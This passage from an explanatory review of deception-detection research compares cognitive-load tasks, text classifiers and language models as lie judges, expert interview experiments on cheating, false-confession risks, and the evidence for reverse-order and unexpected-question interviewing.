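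Sánchez and colleagues increased the load in steps to look for a level that would impair liars but not honest people. Students had to remember the last word of every statement, and the number of words grew from one block to the next. Honest answers were faster than lies except at the highest load, where the difference disappeared. The load impaired truth telling more than lying. The main test of load included only about 24 students, because the others were receiving electrical brain stimulation. It is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the meta-analysis.

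These tasks show that contradicting something you know to be true takes extra time, at least on average over many answers. They are a poor model of a suspect with a prepared story, because each statement in them is new and the liar has to reverse the truth on the spot. A suspect may have invented the story days ago and only have to remember it, while an honest witness may need time to recall what happened. The difference seems to largely disappear in fuller statements. In Hartwig and Bond's figures, which cover 32 samples and 1,330 people, the delay before answering had a correlation of only −0.02 with lying.

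Timing yes-or-no answers also doesn't show how cognitive load affects what people say. Load might make a liar's account less detailed or less consistent even if it slows honest people just as much. The 2018 result is therefore a reason to doubt that load always hurts liars more than honest people, but it doesn't show whether load helps an interviewer judge a full account.

### Computers and language models as judges

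Computers can examine more features of a statement than a person can. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies automatically from text. They found 289 reports and combined the results of 3,653 classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort statements into lies and truths. The average accuracy was 74.4% for equal numbers of lies and truths.

Some of this success probably comes from flaws in the data. About a quarter of the reports used a collection of hotel reviews that combined genuine reviews from TripAdvisor with fake ones written by paid online workers. A classifier could do well by learning how the two groups of writers differ, even if those differences have nothing to do with lying. Only 36 of the 289 reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

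Loconte and colleagues estimate that classifiers also lose an average of 4.7 percentage points of accuracy when researchers test them on a different set of statements from the one they were trained on. In some studies the loss was much larger. Classifiers trained on lies about opinions, for example, did no better than chance on lies about intentions.

Within a single set of statements, though, classifiers can find patterns that people miss. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* describes an earlier study that used transcripts of interviews with unexpected questions. Ordinary judges were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%. A classifier using features chosen from psychological theory scored 69.4%, and one that learned its own features scored 77.3%.

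People do not necessarily benefit from a classifier's help. In a 2021 study by Kleinberg and Verschuere, a classifier was 69% accurate on its own, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its predictions. A later experiment gave 373 people verdicts from a fictitious AI system, with a stated confidence for each. They departed from the verdicts more when the stated confidence was higher, especially when the system called a statement a lie. They also tended to overestimate their own skill, which partly explained their reluctance to follow the system.

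Researchers usually ask language models such as GPT-4o for a verdict without first training them on labelled lies. In the review by Loconte and colleagues, these models did 1.2 percentage points worse than simple statistical classifiers. Smaller models trained specifically for the task did best. The review's searches ended in March 2025, so it does not cover more recent models.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected* (2025) found much the same with four fairly small language models. On most sets of statements, the models did worse than classifiers trained to detect deception, and with simple instructions they tended to label statements truthful. The wording of the instructions affected larger models less, but they were not notably more accurate.

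*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah and colleagues, 2025) reports an apparent exception. Language models did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and on people's opinions of their friends, but reached nearly 80% on testimony from real trials. The trial result is hard to interpret because, as Loconte and colleagues note, researchers who compile such testimony infer who lied from the court's decision. A model might therefore succeed by recognising the kind of testimony that courts reject, and so repeat any mistakes the courts made.

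Language models can also judge people to be lying far more often than human judges do. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model's best accuracy was 57.7%, on people describing their feelings about friends, where it classified 72% of the statements as true. But when people denied cheating in interviews, it classified more than three-quarters of them as liars. On a set of interviews that humans judge with over 70% accuracy, it scored only 15.9% when the proportion of lies was realistic, because most interviewees were then honest and it classified nearly everyone as lying. According to the summary in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), asking the model to act as an FBI agent or a student made no meaningful difference.

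The 2026 study tested whether knowledge of deception research helps language models detect lies. Four models judged 700 human statements, with instructions that gave the main principles of one of seven theories of deception. In half of the trials, the models also received relevant passages from publications on the theory. They were right 54.6% of the time overall, and the passages made no difference to accuracy.

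The choice of theory mainly affected how often the models labeled statements true. They labeled 88% of statements true with truth-default theory and 32% with the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer more checkable details. Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8% across the seven theories.

Overall, the models classified 58.3% of statements as true. Since about half the statements were lies, the models must have been right about roughly 63% of the truths and 46% of the lies. The human judges in Bond and DePaulo's review were right about 61% and 47%. On this evidence, the models distinguished truths from lies about as well as people do. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate than the other three, and none of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

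## Experiments with free questioning, by ordinary people and by experts

An ordinary statement gives a judge little evidence of whether the speaker is lying, but an interviewer can ask for more. The simplest way is to ask a follow-up question, or probe, which requests further information or challenges the speaker's honesty. Early researchers expected probes to improve lie detection because the listener would learn more.

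### Follow-up questions

The first experiments went against the expectation that questioning helps. Levine and McCornack, in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect* (2001), describe a 1989 study in which Buller and colleagues analysed 148 face-to-face interactions. Listeners who probed were no better at detecting lies than those who didn't, but they were more likely to think the speaker was honest, whether or not this was true. Probing made speakers talk longer, pause more and stumble over their words more often. Some of these changes differed between liars and truth tellers, but the differences didn't help listeners detect lies.

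Buller, Strzyzewski and Comstock (1991), in *Interpersonal deception*, had people question either a stranger or a friend, and made half the questioners suspicious beforehand. Neither probing nor suspicion nor friendship improved detection. The suspicious questioners asked questions that sounded less suspicious, apparently to hide their doubts, but the speakers noticed the doubts anyway.

Questioning makes a speaker more believable without making the listener more accurate, a pattern Levine and McCornack call the probing effect. It also affects people who only watch someone else ask the questions. In terms of signal detection, the listener's cut-off shifts towards judging statements true while d′ stays about the same, so a detective who probed would believe more liars.

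Most researchers explained the effect by the speaker's behaviour. They argued that a probe alerts speakers to the listener's suspicion, so speakers try harder to look honest and succeed. Levine and McCornack found the evidence for this weak. Earlier experiments had linked probing to nine changes in behaviour, but six of those should have made speakers look less honest.

To test the explanation directly, the researchers kept the speakers' behaviour constant. Seventeen students filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes, and an assistant then changed two of each student's four answers by half the length of the scale. In a filmed interview, the students had to defend the false answers as well as the true ones. After each answer, the interviewer asked them to say a little more.

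Levine and McCornack took eight of these students, four lying and four truthful, and made four versions of the tape. One kept the interviewer's neutral question. In another, the interviewer first said that the answer sounded reasonable, and in a third, the interviewer expressed doubt about the answer. The last version had no question, so the student's answer continued without interruption. Since only the soundtrack of the question differed, the students looked and sounded the same in every version.

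Each of 337 viewers watched one version, and those who heard a question rated the students as more honest. The students' behaviour could not have caused this difference. The results also counted against the idea that questioning makes listeners more confident in their own judgment and therefore more trusting. Levine and McCornack favour a third explanation, that people use a mental shortcut and find anyone who has answered questions more believable. A second experiment, with 136 people, gave ambiguous results, and a third, with 143, supported the shortcut explanation.

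The edited tapes show that the effect can occur without any change in the speaker, but speakers may also adapt in a live conversation. In the 1991 experiment, liars who sensed suspicion hid signs of nervousness and put on a more positive manner. Both processes would make the listener more likely to believe the speaker.

### Police officers who choose their own questions

Students may be poor interviewers. Earlier comparisons also made the questioners follow a script, as Hartwig (2005) points out in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*. In those comparisons, people who watched did at least as well as the people who asked the questions, and sometimes better.

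In an experiment published in 2004, Hartwig and colleagues let 30 police officers interrogate 30 students however they liked. The officers were criminal investigators with an average of almost 22 years in the police. Some of the students had bought or sold fake drugs in a mock crime. Each officer received a case file and a map of the area, interrogated one student, and watched a recording of a colleague interrogating another.

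The officers were right 56.7% of the time (17 out of 30) both as interrogators and as viewers. Neither result was significantly better than guessing, though the researchers had expected the officers to beat chance in both roles. The officers differed widely in how many questions they asked, what kind, and how often they interrupted.

With 30 verdicts in each role, the officers' true accuracy as interrogators could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 73%. The experiment therefore rules out near-perfect detection by experienced police, but not a moderate benefit from asking questions. In a later study, *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, 22 interviewers judged the people they had questioned themselves. They recognised 71% of the truths and 40% of the lies, an average of 55%, which is almost the same as Bond and DePaulo found for people who mostly just watched.

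In the review *Active Deception Detection*, Levine accepts that merely asking questions detects lies no better than watching the speaker, but argues that interviewers do better when they gather evidence or persuade people to confess. The main support for seeking confessions comes from a series of experiments on cheating.

### A quiz with a chance to cheat

The National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009) describes how Levine's laboratory at Michigan State University set up these experiments. A student arrives for what seems to be a study of teamwork and plays a ten-question trivia game with a partner, who secretly works for the researchers. A stack of banknotes sits in front of each player, and the experimenter removes one for every wrong answer. The questions are hard (one asks who discovered X-rays), so the stacks soon shrink.

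Partway through the game, the experimenter takes a phone call and leaves the room for an emergency. The answers are in a folder within reach. The partner suggests cheating but drops the idea if the student is unwilling. Afterward, an interviewer questions the student on camera.

The researchers know from the partner whether anyone cheated. Students decide for themselves whether to cheat and, if they do, whether to admit it, whereas in most lie-detection experiments researchers tell participants to lie. The students also have something to lose because, as Levine notes in *NSF Truth and Lie Video Collection*, universities punish cheating and this research had federal funding.

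Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) used expert interviewers in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*. According to Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, the first expert trained police and military interrogators and was qualified in the Reid technique, a commercially taught American interrogation method. This expert interviewed 33 students for about four minutes each.

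The expert asked the students how they had known the answers they got right, how someone would cheat, and what their partner would say when questioned next. The expert also warned them of an investigation if they had cheated to sabotage the study, but said that cheating for the money would be less serious. The expert identified all four students who had cheated and accused none of the other 29.

Five American federal agents, each using their own style, then interviewed 89 more students for between three and 18 minutes. Someone had cheated in 40 of these games. In 87 of the 89 interviews (97.8%), the agents judged correctly whether cheating had occurred. In 95.5%, they also correctly identified who, if anyone, had cheated. Three of the agents made no mistakes about whether there had been cheating, and the least accurate was right 94.7% of the time.

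Students who watched the tapes did well too. A group of 34 students watched a random sample of 36 of the agents' interviews and were 93.6% accurate. For the first expert's interviews, the abstract by Levine and colleagues gives 79.1% for 136 students, while Jarrett gives 92.7%. The abstract's figure is safer to use, and a press release carried by Medical Xpress, *Experts close to perfect in determining truth in interrogations* (2014), repeats it.

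### How much of this was lie detection?

No innocent student confessed in either experiment. In the first, all four cheaters confessed before the interview ended, so the expert could have judged every student correctly by believing what each one finally said. In the agents' interviews, 34 of the 40 cases of cheating ended in a confession.

| | First expert | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 33 | 89 |
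| Cases of cheating | 4 | 40 |
| Cases with a confession | 4 | 34 |
| Correct if nobody is called a cheater | 29 (88%) | 49 (55%) |
| Correct if only those who confess are called cheaters | 33 (100%) | 83 (93%) |
| Correct verdicts by the experts | 33 (100%) | 87 (98%) |

The agents got only four more interviews right than they would have by believing every denial unless the person confessed. The students who watched the agents' tapes scored 93.6%, about the same as that rule would have, so they may have needed to do little more than listen for a confession.

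The four extra verdicts are still impressive. Excluding the confessions leaves 55 interviews, six of which involved cheating that nobody admitted. If the agents believed every confession, both of their errors came from these 55, so they caught at least four of the six lies and doubted at most two of the 49 honest denials. Judges with the average accuracy in Bond and DePaulo's review would have caught about three of the six lies and doubted about 19 of the 49 honest denials. The agents seem to have been much better than that, but six lies are a very small sample for estimating skill.

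An earlier experiment gives a better estimate of accuracy without confessions. In 2013, Levine, Shulman and colleagues gave 104 people a chance to cheat on a task, then questioned them in one of four styles. Interviewers avoided accusations, accused them directly, asked bait questions, which hint that evidence might exist, or falsely claimed to have evidence. Another 157 people watched the tapes and were right 72% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 70% without the confessions and to 62% after a further adjustment for the base rate, since most of the people questioned were honest.

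Viewers were 62% accurate, which is better than the usual 54% but far below 98%. The style of questioning did not significantly affect their accuracy, but it did affect how often cheaters confessed. When interviewers presented false evidence, 80% confessed, compared with only 20% under non-accusatory questioning.

This distinction affects what skill the experiments measured and where that skill would be useful, though it may not matter to someone investigating a theft, because a true confession settles the question either way. Persuading someone to confess works only if honesty has some appeal for them. In a mock crime, the experimenter has told the guilty participants to deny everything, so an interviewer who seeks a confession is asking them to break the rules of the study. Medical Xpress notes that earlier experiments with expert interviewers either scripted the questions or ruled out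 confession-seeking, and found accuracy just above 50%. Levine and colleagues limit their claim to situations "where the solicitation of honesty is a viable strategy", in a passage that Jarrett quotes.

### The wording of the question

Some questions may help a judge even when the liar keeps lying. The National Communication Association reports that viewers of the cheating interviews were right at most half the time when the interviewer followed a denial with "Why should I believe you?", but 70% of the time when the interviewer asked what the partner was going to say. Honest students had no ready answer to the first question and looked guilty as they searched for one. They could easily answer the second because they knew what had happened and had no story to coordinate, whereas a cheater had to guess whether the partner would talk.

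In *Diagnostic Utility* (2014), Levine, Blair and Clare tested this idea in six experiments. They define diagnostic utility as how much the information a question draws out helps a judge reach the right conclusion. Good questions led to accuracy above 70% among students and experienced judges, while bad ones led federal agents to do worse than chance.

Buckley and Fränz (2016), in *Deception Detection*, give the results of the sixth experiment, in which people watched 12 interviews with students who all denied cheating. Each of the three sets of questions had four interviews, two with liars and two with honest students. Buckley and Fränz also report a repetition of the experiment with military officers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Officers were called "experienced" if their jobs had regularly included interviewing or interrogation.

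| Accuracy | Question set 1 | Question set 2 | Question set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, experts | 29.2% | 64.3% | 72.4% |
| Original study, students | 39.2% | 66.6% | 72.9% |
| Naval repetition, experienced officers | 31.3% | 54.2% | 70.8% |
| Naval repetition, other officers | 36.2% | 50.0% | 63.8% |

Experience made little consistent difference. The students slightly outscored the experts in the original study, but in the replication the experienced officers did better on two of the three sets.

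The scores for the first set are well below chance. To score 29%, the judges had to find the honest students more suspicious than the liars. Reversing their verdicts would have made them right 71% of the time, so the tapes contained information that separated liars from truth tellers, but the judges misinterpreted it.

The wording of the questions is one possible reason. Another is the choice of students, because each set of questions was used with only four. Two or three sincere-looking liars or shifty-looking truth tellers among them could bring accuracy well below 50% whatever the interviewer asked. The researchers matched each liar with an honest student of the same sex and race and similar appearance, but this did not ensure that the two were equally convincing.

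The naval repetition does not settle this, because it used the same 12 interviews and so shows only that new viewers react to those tapes in much the same way. A stronger test would put each set of questions to many new liars and truth tellers chosen at random. The other experiments in the series make it more likely that wording has a real effect, and the explanation for the question about the partner is plausible, but the exact percentages could easily change with different speakers.

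### Knowing the situation

The question about the partner works only for an interviewer who knows that there was a partner and that the two could have cheated together. Asking students how they got a hard question right also depends on what the interviewer knows. A student might say that a chemistry teacher once told the class about Wilhelm Röntgen, and the interviewer has to judge whether this is likely, given how few students know who discovered X-rays. An interviewer who knows little about the game may find both honest and invented explanations plausible.

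Experiments have shown that knowing the background to a crime, or a speaker's motive, can help people detect lies even when they ask no questions. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, therefore advises interviewers to investigate before they interview. Background knowledge helps them choose questions whose answers can be checked, and judge whether those answers are plausible. They should remain willing to revise their verdict, because an account that seems unlikely at first may seem ordinary after another witness has spoken.

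Levine contrasts this with counting cues such as the number of details. He writes that he has no visual memory and could not describe in visual detail something he had really seen. A judge who relied on detail alone would hold that against him, but someone who knew him would not. This is a fair warning that relying on detail can misjudge individuals, but it does not contradict the finding that judges using detail alone do somewhat better on average.

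Knowing a person's motive can also mislead an investigator, because many people with a reason to steal or cheat do neither. In the quiz, everyone could see the money, so the honest students had the same temptation as the cheats.

### When innocent people confess

A method that relies on confessions is less accurate when some of them are false. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reviews the causes of false confessions and points to databases of wrongful convictions, which include innocent people who confessed to crimes. An interviewer who counts every confession as a detected lie would count these cases as successes.

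Researchers distinguish two broad approaches to questioning suspects. An accusatorial interviewer presumes guilt and tries to get a confession. An information-gathering interviewer asks neutral questions to get a full and reliable account, whether or not it supports the suspicion, and treats a confession as welcome but secondary (Schell-Leugers, 2026).

In 2014, Meissner and colleagues combined the available studies of both approaches. In the 12 laboratory experiments, where the researchers knew who was guilty, each approach could produce more true confessions than direct questions. The accusatorial approach also produced more false confessions, while information gathering reduced them. Meissner and colleagues urged caution because there were so few experiments. They also found five studies of real interrogations, in which both approaches led to more confessions. But *Interview and interrogation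 methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, the protocol for an update of the review, points out that nobody could establish which of those suspects were guilty.

The first expert in the cheating experiments played down the seriousness of cheating for money, a tactic psychologists call minimization. A team that included Alceste and Luke surveyed 87 specialists on confessions, and at least 80% agreed that the evidence linking minimization to false confessions is reliable enough to present in court. At least 80% said the same about false-evidence ploys, the tactic that produced confessions from 80% of cheaters in the 2013 experiment.

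None of the innocent students in these experiments confessed, but the two expert studies included only 78 interviews in which there had been no cheating. If the true rate of false confessions were 3.8%, there would still be about a one-in-20 chance of seeing none in 78 interviews. A rate that low could matter a great deal where few suspects are guilty. Suppose investigators questioned 1,000 people, 50 of whom had cheated. If 85% of the cheaters confessed, as in the agents' interviews, and 3.8% of the innocent people did too, there would be about 43 true confessions and 36 false ones.

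That is an upper limit, and further data suggest that the rate for this task is lower. Levine later re-examined 485 interviews from different versions of the cheating experiment, some with accusatory questions and false evidence, and again found many true confessions and no false ones. He acknowledges that this result conflicts with other experiments on false confessions. His possible explanations include differences in what people think the experimenter wants from them and in their reasons for lying.

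The short interviews may also have protected the innocent. A student who has not cheated can easily keep saying so for four minutes, and knows for certain what happened. A suspect in a police station may face hours of questioning and come to see a confession as the only way out. Welner and DeLisi (2025), in *False Confessions*, argue that staged exercises with students and volunteers cannot reproduce the pressures of a serious criminal investigation, and so are a weak basis for conclusions about police interrogation. The company that teaches the Reid technique has their article on its website. Their criticism is reasonable, but it applies equally to the experiments in which experts detected nearly every cheat and no innocent student confessed.

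Starting from a presumption of guilt carries a further danger. Interviewers often decide whom to press by first judging who is lying. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) observe that police commonly assume, with little if any evidence, that investigators can become highly accurate at this. If investigators are right only slightly more often than chance, as Hartwig's 30 officers were, much of the pressure will fall on people who told the truth the first time.

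British police have had to rely less on pressure since 1986, when the Police and Criminal Evidence Act changed how officers questioned suspects. Hartwig cites observers who counted 165 uses of persuasive tactics in 60 interrogations in 1979, but 42 in 68 interrogations in 1986. Before the law, two studies found that 61% and 68% of suspects confessed or made some admission. Three later studies found 59%, 55% and 46%, and Hartwig attributes the two lowest figures to samples with more serious crimes, in which suspects confess less often. Police therefore seem to have given up much of the pressure while still getting most of the confessions, although these studies cannot show how many confessions were true in either period.

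## Experiments that make the interview mentally harder

An interviewer who does not press for a confession needs questions that help even when the suspect keeps lying. Aldert Vrij, Ronald Fisher, Pär Anders Granhag and other psychologists have looked for such questions by trying to make lying mentally harder, which they call the cognitive approach. *Translating theory into practice*, an evaluation of a workshop that teaches the approach, presents it as a way to strengthen otherwise faint and unreliable cues to lying.

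### Why a liar should have more to keep in mind

In *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection*, Vrij, Mann and colleagues (2008) give six reasons why lying can take more effort than telling the truth. Liars have to make up a story, hold back the truth, watch their own behaviour, watch the listener's reactions and remind themselves to keep playing the part. They also have to call up the lie on purpose, whereas the truth often comes to mind automatically.

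All this should leave a liar with less attention to spare, so an extra demand should disrupt liars more than honest people. But Vrij and colleagues accept that lying is not always harder than telling the truth. The reasoning applies only if the speaker wants to be believed and the truth is easy to remember. Experimenters meet both conditions by paying people to be convincing and interviewing them soon after the event. People interviewed by detectives usually want to be believed, but they may no longer remember the event clearly.

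One of the approach's three techniques is to impose cognitive load, for example by saying, "Tell me what happened, starting with the moment you walked in here and working backwards." This is hard because people store events in the order they happened, and because going backwards makes it harder to rely on a general idea of how such events usually go. Researchers have also imposed load by making people speak a foreign language or keep eye contact with the interviewer.

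Another technique is to ask unexpected questions. Liars often prepare for an interview, but preparation helps only if they guess the questions. In an experiment reported in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018), pairs of people either had lunch together or pretended that they had. One question was "In relation to the front door, where did you and your friend sit?" Lying pairs contradicted each other more than honest pairs did, but only on questions about space and time, such as this one.

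The remaining technique is to encourage people to say more. An interviewer might play a recording of someone describing an unrelated event at length, which psychologists call a model statement, and then ask the interviewee to describe their evening in as much detail. An honest person can search their memory for more. A liar has to invent each extra detail, remember it and hope that nobody checks it. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, think this is the most promising of the three techniques, but it does not always work. In a 2019 experiment with Arab interviewees, summarised by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, the model statement did not affect truth tellers and liars differently, although it had in an earlier study.

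These techniques suit lies about events. For lies about opinions, Leal, Vrij and colleagues proposed the devil's advocate interview in 2010. The interviewer first asks why the person holds the opinion and then asks them to argue the other side. People usually have more to say for what they really believe, so a liar may argue better for the other side, which is their real view. The second question is easier for the liar than for the honest person, so the method doesn't depend on overloading anyone. Interviewers could misjudge an honest person who has thought carefully about both sides.

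### Telling the story backwards

Vrij and colleagues tested reverse-order recall with 80 students at a British university. Half played the board game Connect 4 against a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. One person interrupted the game to wipe a blackboard, and another came in looking for a wallet and then said that £10 was missing from it. The other 40 students never played but took the £10, read a description of the game and the interruptions, and had to claim that they had been playing. All 80 students expected to receive £10 if they convinced the interviewer and to do a writing task if they failed.

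A uniformed police officer, who did not know which students were lying, asked each one for a full account. Half the liars and half the truth tellers had to tell it backwards, starting with their arrival in the interview room and ending with how they had come to be with their partner.

The researchers then measured 16 features of speech and behaviour. When students told the story in the normal order, the only reliable difference was that liars moved their hands and fingers less. When students told it in reverse order, many more features differed. Honest students mentioned an average of 9.0 details about what they had heard, compared with 5.4 for liars, and gave 19 details of time and place, compared with 12. They also spoke faster, at 164 words a minute to the liars' 142.

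Some differences went against the prediction. The researchers had expected mental effort to make liars blink and move their legs less, but liars who told their stories in reverse order did more of both. The researchers concluded that the task had made liars nervous as well as making them think harder. This is plausible, but it means that under the theory, a change in either direction would have counted as a sign of lying.

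In a second experiment, 55 British police officers each watched 12 of the recorded interviews, half of them with liars. The 31 officers who watched reverse-order interviews were right 58% of the time, and the 24 who watched ordinary ones were right 46% of the time. Accuracy was 60% compared with 42% for lies, and 56% compared with 50% for truths.

The gap of 12 percentage points probably exaggerates the benefit of reverse order. Officers who watched the ordinary interviews scored below the 54% average that Bond and DePaulo found, and significantly below chance on the lies. Officers who watched the reverse-order interviews beat that average by only four points. Each group also watched a different set of six liars and six truth tellers, so a few unusually convincing or shifty students could account for part of the gap.

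### The dispute over the average

Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) combined studies of all three techniques, including 14 that compared the cognitive approach directly with a standard interview. Total accuracy was 71% with the cognitive approach and 56% with the standard one. Accuracy was 67% versus 57% for truths, and 67% versus 47% for lies.

The 71% overall accuracy is odd, because anyone who correctly judges 67% of truths and 67% of lies is right 67% of the time, whatever the mixture. Some studies probably reported only a total, so the averages would cover different sets of studies. The techniques that add mental load did worse than the approach as a whole, with 58% accuracy on truths and 63% on lies.

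Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach to lie detection*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Vrij, Fisher and Blank had overstated the evidence. They objected that the 71% figure combined human judgements with classifications made by statistical formulas. According to Parkhouse and Ormerod, the reanalysis gave 62% for human judges and 78% for formulas, so 71% described neither well. For an officer who has to decide unaided, 62% is the relevant figure. Formulas fitted to statements whose truth is already known also tend to seem more accurate than they are.

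In *A re-analysis that supports our main results* (2017), Vrij, Fisher and Blank replied that they had averaged the two kinds of result for statistical reasons and that this was not a confound in the statistical sense. Even if "confound" is the wrong word, the 71% is still not an estimate of how well people can detect lies.

Levine, Blair and Carpenter also found that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low, which would make almost any alternative look good. The 56% average is close to the usual 54% for human judges, but it also includes results from formulas, whose accuracy Hartwig and Bond estimated at 68%. If half of the results had come from people and half from formulas at those usual rates, the average would have been 61%. Vrij, Fisher and Blank replied that whether the figures look low depends on the benchmark. That is true, and the 61% depends on an assumed even split,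 but their own reverse-order experiment shows how much a poor comparison group can add to the apparent benefit.

The last objection was that the least reliable data gave the strongest support. Vrij, Fisher and Blank pointed out that this relationship was not statistically significant even in their critics' own analysis (p = 0.16). If reliability made no difference, a relationship at least that strong would appear by chance about one time in six. The objection is therefore unproven but not refuted. The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest, since the reply describes both analyses as finding a modest improvement.

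### Judges who know what to look for

In *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, Mac Giolla and Luke (2020) counted only human judgements, which avoided the problem of mixed results. Average accuracy was 60.0%, but it fell to 55.0% after a correction for bias (95% confidence interval 48.8% to 61.2%), so the corrected average could be no better than guessing.

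But that average of 60.0% combined two groups of observers. Naive observers, who did not know which cues to look for, scored 52.4%, while informed observers scored 75.8% (confidence interval 71.5% to 79.9%). The average is closer to the naive observers' score, which suggests that most of the evidence came from them.

Both figures can be right if the cognitive approach gives judges better cues but only those who know what to look for can use them well. For example, asking for a story in reverse order might lead liars to mention fewer sounds. An observer who knows that honest people tend to remember more sounds can look for this difference, but one who is watching for nervous hands gains little from it.

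Some of the 23-point difference probably comes from briefing the judges. When Verschuere and colleagues told judges to rely on detail alone, accuracy rose to between 59% and 66% in two of their experiments, even though the interviews included no questions designed to make lying harder. A fair test would have both naive and informed judges assess both ordinary and cognitive interviews. The effect of the interview technique would then be the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of interview when judges have the same briefing.

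Brennen and Magnussen point out another problem with many experiments in which judges learn a cue and then assess a series of statements. Suppose a judge knows that lies tend to be shorter. If the first statement is 170 words, the judge can't tell whether that is long or short. After reading several more, the judge might notice that most are around either 150 or 200 words, and start treating 175 as the dividing line. A police officer with one suspect has no such series to compare against.

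This could raise the scores of informed observers in particular, because naive observers also see a series of statements but do not know which feature to compare. The cut-off between lies and truths can also affect accuracy substantially. With equal numbers of lies and truths, bell curves of equal spread and the best possible cut-off, accuracy of 75.8% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4. If a judge with the same d′ set the cut-off one standard deviation too far towards belief, they would recognise 96% of truths but only 38% of lies, and their accuracy would fall to 67%.

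Brennen and Magnussen suggest testing this by giving each trained judge only one statement, or by reanalysing old experiments using only each judge's first decision. Until researchers do this, 75.8% is best treated as the accuracy of informed judges who can compare many similar interviews.

Practical training has produced even higher scores. Brennen and Magnussen describe a study in which experienced American police officers spent eight hours learning a related method called Assessment Criteria Indicative of Deception. Their accuracy rose from barely above chance to around 90%. But the officers judged recorded statements, and much of the evidence for the method comes from a single laboratory. Brennen and Magnussen do not think it is close to ready for police use.

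### Where the techniques failed or gave mixed results

An airport officer may need to ask what someone plans to do, which is harder than asking about something that has already happened. In *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*, Fenn, McGuire and colleagues (2015) gave 19 students ten minutes to plan a trip to the library. The honest students were going to find a book and a periodical, while the liars were going to steal them and could prepare a cover story. A member of the team stopped each student on the way, and an interviewer asked them to describe what they had been about to do, in either normal or reverse order.

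Among 145 people who watched the recordings online, reverse order reduced accuracy on truths from 47% to 37%. Accuracy on lies rose from 36% to 40%, which was not statistically significant. Observers thought the honest students were thinking harder than the liars, and reverse order increased this difference. Fenn and colleagues explain that describing a real plan is demanding in itself, because people have to imagine something that has not happened yet.

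That explanation is reasonable, but the experiment had only four honest students in the reverse-order condition and five in the other. With 145 observers, the estimates for those nine students are precise, but they don't show how other honest students would come across. One or two anxious people among the four could have produced much of the difference.

Parkhouse and Ormerod ran a larger test of unexpected questions. Sixty students went between two university buildings on an errand that involved collecting coloured box files from a room. Another 60 saw the instructions and a map but stayed behind and pretended to have done the errand. Ten doctoral students each interviewed 12 people, using a fixed list of ten questions. The first five questions were always general, and the last five were either also general, about planning, or about space and time. For example, interviewers asked what the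 person would have done if the main door had been locked (a planning question) or asked for a description of the room where the boxes were (a question about space).

The interviewers were right 48% of the time with general questions, 50% with planning questions and 65% with questions about space and time. None of these scores differed significantly from chance. Parkhouse and Ormerod then showed transcripts of the last five answers to 111 visitors at a university open day, who scored 52%, 58% and 68%. The last two scores were significantly better than chance. The researchers concluded that unexpected questions help only people who assess the interview afterwards.

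Their results do not clearly support that conclusion. With questions about space and time, the interviewers and readers scored almost the same, at 65% and 68%. The main difference is that the interviewers made only 40 of these judgements and the readers made 222. The interviewers' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%, so they may have benefited as much as the readers.

The table compares these tests with the police officers' judgements of the Connect 4 interviews. The d′ values are calculated from the average accuracy on truths and lies. A negative d′ means judges found the truths more suspicious than the lies.

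| Technique and judges | Ordinary questions: truths / lies right | d′ | Harder questions: truths / lies right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse order, past event, police observers | 50% / 42% | −0.20 | 56% / 60% | 0.40 |
| Reverse order, plans, online observers | 47% / 36% | −0.43 | 37% / 40% | −0.59 |
| Planning questions, interviewers | 75% / 20% | −0.17 | 60% / 40% | 0.00 |
| Planning questions, transcript readers | 60% / 43% | 0.08 | 58% / 58% | 0.40 |
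| Space and time questions, interviewers | 75% / 20% | −0.17 | 75% / 55% | 0.80 |
| Space and time questions, transcript readers | 60% / 43% | 0.08 | 67% / 70% | 0.96 |

Questions about space and time worked best for both kinds of judge. They helped people catch more lies without making them doubt more of the honest students. Planning questions were less useful, perhaps because a liar with a map can say what they would have done about a locked door nearly as well as someone who made the trip. The questions about space and time also included an instruction to describe the errand in reverse order, so the experiment cannot show how much each element contributed.

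### Whether load is the reason

According to the theory, unexpected questions should make an interview harder mainly for liars. Parkhouse and Ormerod asked all 120 students to rate how demanding their interview had been, on a scale from 1 to 7. Liars gave an average of 4.5 and truth tellers 2.3. Unexpected questions raised the ratings, but by about the same amount in both groups. The theory also doesn't fit experiments that timed short answers, in which an extra task slowed truthful answers more than lies.

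Questions about space and time may work simply because honest people know the answers. A student who has never been in the room can only guess what it looks like, however calm and alert they are. An interviewer who accepts this explanation would ask about things that only an honest person is likely to know, and would have no reason to make the interview more tiring.

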